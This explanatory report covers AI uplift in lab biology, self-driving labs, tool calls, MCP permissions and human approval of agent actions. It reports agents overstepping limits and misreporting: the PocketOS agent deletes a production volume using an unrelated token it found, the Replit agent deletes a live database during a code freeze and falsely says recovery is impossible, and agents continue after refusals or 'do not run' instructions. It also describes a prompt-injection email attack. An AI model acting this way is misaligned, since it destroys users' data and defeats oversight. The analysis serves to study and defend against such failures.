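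The trial is more informative about very large effects. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. If 27% of the 77 people with models had succeeded, about 21 would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore good evidence that models of that period did not turn most beginners into competent technicians within eight weeks. It can't exclude a smaller rise, such as from 5% to 10%, which could matter a lot if many people were trying.

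Finer measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In one core task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

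METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure a model's capability combined with the participants' skill in using it. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users did no better in the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

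### Bad hands or bad advice

A natural explanation for the result is that the models' information was adequate but the novices lacked the manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from a similar premise, that the main barrier for an untrained person is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge.

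Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge that reading. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND, they reexamined the conversations and notebooks from the trial. In the first step of one task, which needed no manual skill, participants chose materials from a list and a method for using them. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many of those 56 had also requested extra items, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did.

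This makes the manual part look considerably easier. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but 12 out of the 29 who had the right materials is 41%. Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. Still, much of what looked like a lack of skill came from choices made at a screen, where the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A better model could therefore help more people succeed even if their manual skill stayed the same.

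Other evidence also suggests that novices gain most in screen work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, though they still got most answers wrong. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that security planners risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience.

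Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the large trial with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection compared its new Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, in a small trial, but the participants were novices who only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes laboratory trials for more capable models as at an early stage. Part of the difficulty is keeping up with new models. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

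### Laboratories that run themselves

Machines can also replace people who lack the skill to carry out a model's instructions. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment and turns it into a protocol that machines can execute. Robots carry it out, instruments measure the outcome, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such systems in chemistry, materials science and protein engineering. Many of them chose experiments with statistical methods rather than language models, but developers increasingly use language models to connect the parts, since a model can read an instrument's manual and write commands for it.

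A-Lab, an early automated system for making inorganic materials, combined computer predictions of promising materials, recipes extracted from published papers, robots to follow them, and software to interpret the measurements. Its developers published their results in 2023, including claims to have made new materials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that they issued a correction in January 2026, revising claims about which materials were new and how the syntheses had turned out. Although robots had done a lot of the work, people took another two years to work out what the system had made.

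In a more recent project, *LabApprentice* (2026), a language model took over more of the technician's job. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and the instruments. The researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each run had met its criteria, so they could catch a wrong question or a false success that would otherwise go unnoticed. One run was a partial exception, because the model labelled the example images for a classifier it used to read a display. If it had labelled an image wrongly, it might then have misread the display in the same way every time.

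Automation of this kind removes several of the losses in the two trials. The robot receives the protocol exactly as the model wrote it, so nobody skips a line or picks the wrong item from a list of suggestions. Instruments send their readings straight back to the model, so it doesn't depend on a tired novice to decide which facts to mention. This helps only with facts that an instrument measures. A person in the room may also notice an odd smell or a loose tube that nobody had planned to check for.

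A person who carries out a model's instructions can also catch its errors. Some of Bean's participants noticed that a model had gone wrong and steered the conversation back, whereas a robot will generally execute a bad command if the command is valid. Errors can also do more harm in a laboratory than in a chat, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. A system can also follow its protocol, measure correctly and draw a consistent conclusion while investigating the wrong question, and no sensor would detect that failure.

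### Robots outside the laboratory

A laboratory robot works in a space that people have arranged for it, but a general-purpose robot would need to cope with homes and factories, which are less orderly. It would also need to be very reliable, because most jobs consist of several tasks and one failure can spoil the job. A robot that succeeded at each task 60% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five tasks in a five-task job only about one time in thirteen.

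How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate program that has already learned movements such as walking or grasping. The model decides what the robot should do, and the controller works out how to move it. Without such a controller, the frontier models could not control humanoid robots, though newer models had made real gains.

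The controller's manual skill often comes from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Developers can therefore give a machine the tacit knowledge that novices lacked in the biology trial, without anyone having to put it into words, at least for movements a person can demonstrate through a robot.

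A newer problem is the long delay between commands when a language model operates a robot, which the essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes to slow reasoning and internet connections. A person can catch a glass that is tipping over, but a model may still be generating its reply when the glass lands, or may send a command that suited the scene a few seconds earlier. The essay also warns that controlling robots with language models may be less reliable than using established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could injure someone. Its author expects developers to overcome these limits.

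## Tool calls: how text operates other software

Ordinary software is much easier for a language model to operate than a robot, which needs a separate controller to turn the model's text into movement, because software already takes written commands from other programs. Banks, email services and cloud providers offer interfaces that accept these commands, and many of the interfaces are older than language models. A model uses them by writing structured requests known as tool calls.

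### One call from start to finish

Suppose a car rental company gives an assistant a tool for cancelling bookings, and an employee types that the customer with booking 4471 has phoned to cancel. The company's software sends the model this message along with a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a short description and a schema, which specifies what information the tool needs and in what form. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the tools' code. It has to choose a tool based on these entries, so a careless description can lead it to choose the wrong one.

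The model then writes something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "arguments": { "booking_id": "4471" }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the booking yet. As Anthropic puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own." The software first checks the form of the request, such as whether a tool called cancel_booking exists and whether the booking number has the right format. A request with no number would fail this check, but one with the number 4417 would pass because the format is right, even though that booking belongs to a different customer.

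Next, the software attaches a credential, usually a token that it stores itself, so the model doesn't need to see it. The booking system checks the token and cancels the booking. It would do the same if the request came from an employee's click or an old script, as long as the token was valid.

The result comes back as text, and the software adds it to the conversation. The model can then write another tool call or answer the employee. This continues until the model replies without a tool call or stops for some other reason. An agent working on a long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

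Error messages also go back to the model, which can act on them. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool rejects a departure date in the past and gives the current date, so the model can correct the request and try again. Agents are much more useful when they can recover from small mistakes without help. But a model can also respond to an obstacle by looking for another way to finish the job, as the agent at PocketOS did.

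For web searches and some code execution, Anthropic runs the tool-call loop on its own servers rather than in the developer's software. A call has usually finished before it is reported to the developer's program, so a check there would come too late to stop it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Without a common standard, developers would have to connect every assistant to every service separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives them a shared format. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, and it manages the connection to the model, permissions and consent. A server offers tools and can run on the user's machine or on a company's computers across the internet. A client is the part of the host that communicates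 with one server, so a host connected to a calendar and a bank would run two clients.

The standard is designed to keep servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another. But the host holds the whole conversation, so information from one server can end up in a request to another, which matters if an outsider has planted instructions in the conversation.

MCP recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it, and leaves the design of any approval prompt to the host. The July 2026 version of the standard makes it easier for a server to pause during a call and ask the user a question. In the release post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) team, a manager at the database company Supabase says the company's tools will be able to ask the user to confirm before running a query that would delete data. It seems sensible for the server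 to ask, because the company that runs the database has better information than the host about what a query will destroy, though the host still has to pass the question on to a person.

The same post reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, a fourfold increase during the year. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind of software, so the number of users is certainly much smaller.

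### What a token allows

A token's scope is what it lets its holder do. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), opening a file requires the scope "files:read", while changing one requires "files:write". If a model whose token has only the first scope tries to save a file, the server refuses, whatever the model's reason for the request, and names the missing scope. The host can then ask the user to approve a token with more access.

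Developers often give a model written rules in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's message. A rule such as "never change these files" makes a change less likely, perhaps much less likely, because developers train models to follow such rules. But the file server never receives the rule and checks only the token. If the model writes a request to change a file anyway, and the token has the write scope, the change goes through. The rule therefore affects how often the model uses its write permission but doesn't remove that permission.

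A rule given to the model and an access token with narrow permissions usually have the same result, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. The results differ when the model makes a mistake or an attacker persuades it to ignore the rule, which are the cases people want a limit for.

Scopes help only where somebody has set them up, and authorization is optional in MCP. A server on the user's own machine usually doesn't use it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the protocol's documentation as warning that such a server "runs with your user account permissions", so unless something else confines it, it can open any file the user can open. MCP's guidance is to request only the access a job needs, but narrow tokens lead to more refusals and interruptions, which gives developers a reason to request everything at the start.

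Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, so where people store tokens also matters. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that over 42,000 MCP addresses on the public internet were leaking keys and credentials in January 2026.

### Narrow tools and whole computers

The cancel_booking tool can do only one thing, but a shell tool runs whatever command the model writes. A computer-use tool lets the model operate a desktop roughly as a person would. The software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a request to click at a certain point or type text. Anthropic publishes standard formats for shell, desktop and browser tools, and has trained its models on thousands of successful examples of their use. It says the models call these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that developers define themselves.

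A developer can list in advance everything a narrow tool can do. A browser tool can do whatever the logged-in user could do on any website. A click might open a photograph or confirm a bank transfer, but in both cases the request has the same form, with two numbers giving a position on the screen. A program that checks only that form can't tell the two clicks apart. To judge a click, the program or a person has to know what was on the screen.

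*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) explains why permissions are harder to set for general tools than for narrow ones. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, so a user can block it. A browser can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware, and blocking it would prevent both. Some coding agents therefore let users permit or block specific narrow tools but ask for a person's approval when a general tool does something risky. Stein expects reviewing these requests to become arduous as general tools spread.

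An agent with a general tool can also bypass the limits on a narrow one. Railway, the cloud host in the PocketOS case, offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools. Users choose which projects the server can reach, and its short-lived tokens are never stored on the user's disk. But an agent that also has a shell can send a request straight to Railway's programming interface, using any token it finds on the machine, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that with these predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong when the agent has a shell.

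### What tools developers have built

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools published on 19,388 MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three groups by what they do, and human reviewers agreed with 81% of its labels in a sample. Stein used downloads as a proxy for use.

| Type | What it does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
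|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads or finds information | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or ideas | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the model | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary, gives the starting figure as 24%, but the increase is large either way. Neither version explains the difference. Several other numbers also differ slightly, so the two versions may use different cuts of the data. There were also few downloads in the early months, so a small change in the data could move the share by a few points.

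The main cause was the growing popularity of general tools that operate browsers and computers. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of servers offering them included the ability to act. Nearly all tools that only read information are narrow. So the tools with the most power to change things are mostly those whose possible effects are hardest to list in advance.

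Software development dominates, with 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. In medicine, tools tend to process images rather than authorise prescriptions. Finance has more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would predict. The institute counted 46 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Many of them are for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Stein's paper reports 47 and then 1,578, but its second count is from February 2026.

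That growth is less striking because developers seem to have added payments to MCP about as fast as they added everything else. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools rose about 36-fold and the number of servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold. The absolute number still matters because a model's mistake with any of those servers could cost someone money.

The supply of tools also depends less and less on how much code people can write. The share of new servers that showed signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

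Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with one tool that reads files and nine that change them adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads files. A program that sets up a fresh virtual computer each morning may add an installation every day, while a company that installs a server once and calls it a million times adds only one. Servers that run over the internet may not be counted at all. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The 65% is good evidence that people now commonly give agents the ability to change things, but it doesn't mean that 65% of agents' calls change anything.

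*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, has a much larger count of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. Cohere gathered listings from seven public directories, whereas Stein used two main sources and discarded most of the candidates when checking them, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure growth. Cohere asked whether each tool could carry out a whole task from a US government database of occupations. Only 2.6% could, and 419 of the 923 occupations had no tools at all. These figures cover published tools, whether or not anybody uses them, and leave out the private servers that companies build for themselves.

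The 2.6% figure is a poor guide to the harm agents could cause. A tool that deletes a storage volume doesn't complete any occupation's task, but one call to it can stop a business from operating. An agent can also combine several small tools to do a job that none of them could do alone.

### Agents that use a person's own accounts

These counts exclude much of what ordinary users do, because someone who connects a calendar to a chatbot usually changes a setting without downloading anything. Consumer products have followed developers' tools by some months. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, Anthropic added calendar tools to its chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute, agents can now send emails, browse the web and make financial transactions, often with minimal human oversight. Stein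 mentions that Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, can book flights.

Such an agent works with its user's permissions, and how broad these are depends on how the user connects it. In Stein's example, a user who wants ChatGPT to find a document in Google Drive can either turn on a tool made for Drive or give a browser tool their Google password. The password may also open the user's email, and anyone who can read a person's email can often reset the passwords for other services. Few people who want help with one document would knowingly grant that much access.

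If a user asks an agent with an ordinary credit card to buy a pair of shoes for under £80, the £80 limit is only an instruction, and the agent can still spend up to the card's limit. A prepaid card with £80 on it would stop the agent from spending more than that, even if it misread the price.

### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

PocketOS's database was deleted on Friday, 24 April 2026. Cyber Security News dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same article puts the deletion one day after 23 April. The AI Incident Database gives the 24th, which also fits the account by the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

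The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it found a credential that didn't match. It set out to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, where a person might have asked a colleague for the right credential.

It needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that the company would never have stored it there if anyone had known it could also delete volumes.

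Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively a master key. The access levels Abdelwahab lists did let a customer limit where a token worked, down to a single environment within one project. But apart from the system for outside applications, he describes no way to limit which operations a token allowed. The domains presumably belonged to the live service, so even the narrowest ordinary token for the job might have allowed its holder to delete the live volume.

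Railway's programming interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation, as designed. Railway's documentation included a warning that the command was permanent. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, on 13 April. In a thread on Railway's help forum titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the dashboard's undo window did not cover the deletion.

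The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself and stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted them all. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

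PocketOS eventually recovered all its data from Railway's offsite copies, but it was lucky in how the data was deleted. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted data with a command inside a database and asked for the same recovery. The reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the loss of a whole volume.

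### What would have stopped it

Using a token that could only manage domains is the one change that would have stopped this deletion. Railway would have refused the request even if the agent had made the same bad plan. This isn't a guarantee, because the agent might then have searched for another token, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a second one on the machine.

A simple confirmation step might have failed, because an agent that can send a deletion request can often send a "yes" too. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message. Railway has since added an undo window to its programming interface, which PocketOS could probably have used to reverse the deletion the same afternoon. An undo window also helps when a person or agent with permission to delete volumes picks the wrong one, a mistake that a narrow token can't protect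 against. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

Firmer instructions look like the weakest remedy, since the agent already had some. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The second rule didn't strictly cover storage volumes, though its purpose was clear enough. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible one whether or not it is accurate. The reply does suggest that the model had received the rules. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the limits built into tokens and programming interfaces instead.

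### A code freeze in words

A similar deletion happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies.

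In a traditional software team, a manager can enforce a freeze by revoking the team's permission to release changes, but Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent kept the same access to the database during the freeze, so nothing blocked its deletion request.

The two cases need different remedies. The PocketOS agent used a token that was unrelated to its work, so the company would have lost nothing by narrowing the token's permissions. Replit's agent needed to change a database to build the application. Its user could have withdrawn that permission during the freeze, but the agent could still have damaged the live data at other times. A better remedy was to give it a test database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced after the incident that the company would separate test and live databases automatically.

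Lemkin also recovered his data with Replit's restore function, though the agent had told him recovery was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data because of a false statement rather than the deletion. Stein includes the Replit case among incidents that happened because agents had tools for irreversible actions, but the deletion was reversible.

Replit also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Such a mode can limit the agent if the software successfully blocks its tool calls. Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, already marketed a planning mode like this. By Crane's account, in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode's enforcement, after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands.

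## Approval prompts: how often a person checks an agent's action

When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software can show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse the call before it runs. If the software works properly, a refusal stops that call regardless of the model's instructions. An approval prompt is therefore a firmer check than a rule typed into the conversation, such as Lemkin's code freeze, but it still depends on the user giving the right answer.

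Coding agents usually ask for approval of only some actions. OpenAI says its coding agent Codex typically asks before actions such as leaving the sandbox (the restricted area it works in), using the network, or running a command outside a trusted set. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or that type of action for the whole session.

### What a person needs to know to answer

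Most prompts show the command the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. To judge the command, the user has to know what is in the file, which systems the code will reach, whether the task calls for it, and whether anyone could undo the result. A prompt before the PocketOS deletion might have shown only a web address and a volume's identifier, and neither would have revealed that the volume held the live database.

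The same paper examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for an informed answer. Because all the reports involve harm, they don't show how often prompts work.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about approval prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some said they look at only part of the prompt, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

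Refusing a request blocks one call, but the agent may still pursue the plan behind it. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, after which Codex stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

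Trębacz and colleagues add that some users approve commands because they lack the expertise to understand them. Reducing the number of prompts won't help these users, though it may help a tired expert.

Many users reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff's settings allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice allows almost anything. With settings like these, a dangerous command may run without a prompt.

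An attacker could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because even a perfectly careful user would accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. To judge that, we also need to know how many requests users should have refused.

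In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

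Those participants approved about 73% of all requests. If they had been just as careful but only 2% of requests had gone beyond the task, they would have approved 93%, the same as Anthropic's first figure, while still blocking about 60% of the overreach. A group that refused 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but block only 7% of the overreach.

Anthropic later ran a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

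This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands. But it may exaggerate the problem, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and knew someone was evaluating them, so some may have assumed nothing could really break. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default.

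The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

The number of prompts is probably not the whole explanation. Yan had two other groups, who saw 10 or 11 prompts on average instead of 18. The first had a model handle some of the actions, and the second set standing rules in advance. When asked about an action beyond the task, the first group approved it 46% of the time and the second 67%, compared with 40% for people who saw every prompt. The 67% partly reflects selection, since people who had ruled out a type of action never saw a prompt for it. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, the share of overreaching actions that the second group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who reviewed every action.

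Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome.

People are more likely to reject a request that gives them something to think about. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and leaves more room for disagreement about taste, so the gap doesn't only reflect how closely people pay attention.

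### Watching, and reviewing afterwards

A user can also watch the agent run and interrupt if something looks wrong, or leave it alone and review the result at the end. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52% check the result afterwards and 31% review changes step by step. Many people combine these methods. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study of developers, Dhanorkar (2026) also counts as oversight the work people do beforehand, such as setting limits and planning the task with the agent.

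Watching an agent work takes less effort than approving every step, and the person can see how one action leads to the next. But the person has to notice a problem in time to stop it, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Reviewing afterwards allows more time to think and suits work that is easy to undo, such as edits to a file with a saved earlier version, but it doesn't suit actions like sending an email, which a later review can't reverse.

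A review can also look thorough and still fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work, and many ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

### Anthropic's measurements of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the programming interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse them only individually. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, though these cover a single product used mostly for software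 work.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which still comes to about 8,000 calls. Supervision varied with the task and with the user's experience:

| Measure | Data source | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
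| Tool calls with some human involvement | Programming interface | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Claude Code | About 20% among new users | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% among new users | About 9% among experienced users |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

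All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and users of other companies' models may behave differently. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting most of the underlying data. In the checks staff could make, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

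The estimate of human oversight may also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. The 0.8% figure has a similar weakness, since the text near a tool call may not mention whether backups exist.

Looking at calls one at a time also misses harm that comes from a sequence. An agent might read a customer list and then send an email, and each call could look ordinary even if the email contained the list. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests rather than real work, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its data went through.

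### Is supervision eroding or moving?

On one reading, people check agents less as they get used to them, and least on the hardest tasks. The use of automatic approval doubles as people gain experience, and human involvement is 20 percentage points lower on complex tasks than on the simplest ones. Interruptions rise by only four percentage points, which seems a small substitute for approving each action.

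Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve every step can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Approving each step also becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users could make some decisions without having to interrupt it.

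The increase in automatic approval with experience has other possible causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may only reflect people finding the setting. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the product several times a day. These users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

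Newer data from outside the AI companies show that users often correct coding agents, but mostly after the agent has produced its output. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, and although the sessions covered several companies' agents, about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

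However, most interruptions don't seem to be about preventing harm. In Anthropic's study, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

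The survey also found little sign that people make up for the prompts they don't review closely. Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and reviewing code may not reveal a command that deletes data. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to review prompts less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. For most types of action, developers on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than others did. The answers were self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

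Both readings therefore seem partly right. Supervision has moved to where it helps people get good work out of an agent. But protection against a single destructive action has probably weakened, because a person has to check the action before it happens to prevent it.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor has done the same for new users. About 7% of Cursor chats with automated review interrupt the user at least once. At OpenAI, Codex sessions with automated review stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than those with manual approval.

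Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice works only if the user knows a task is high-stakes before it starts, but the PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment.

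## When text from outsiders steers a connected model

In a prompt injection, a stranger causes the harmful action by writing text that the model will read while it works, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database made its own mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An agent that summarises the inbox for a user has to read this email along with the rest. If the attack works, the agent sends the stranger a month of messages, just as it would carry out a real request from the user. The mail system accepts the command because it arrives with the user's credential. The attacker needs no password and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who owns them.

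The text could also be in a web page, a support ticket or a code repository (a shared store of a project's files). Outsiders are often allowed to write in these places.

### Material to read and instructions to follow

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any email from a stranger as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models therefore can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

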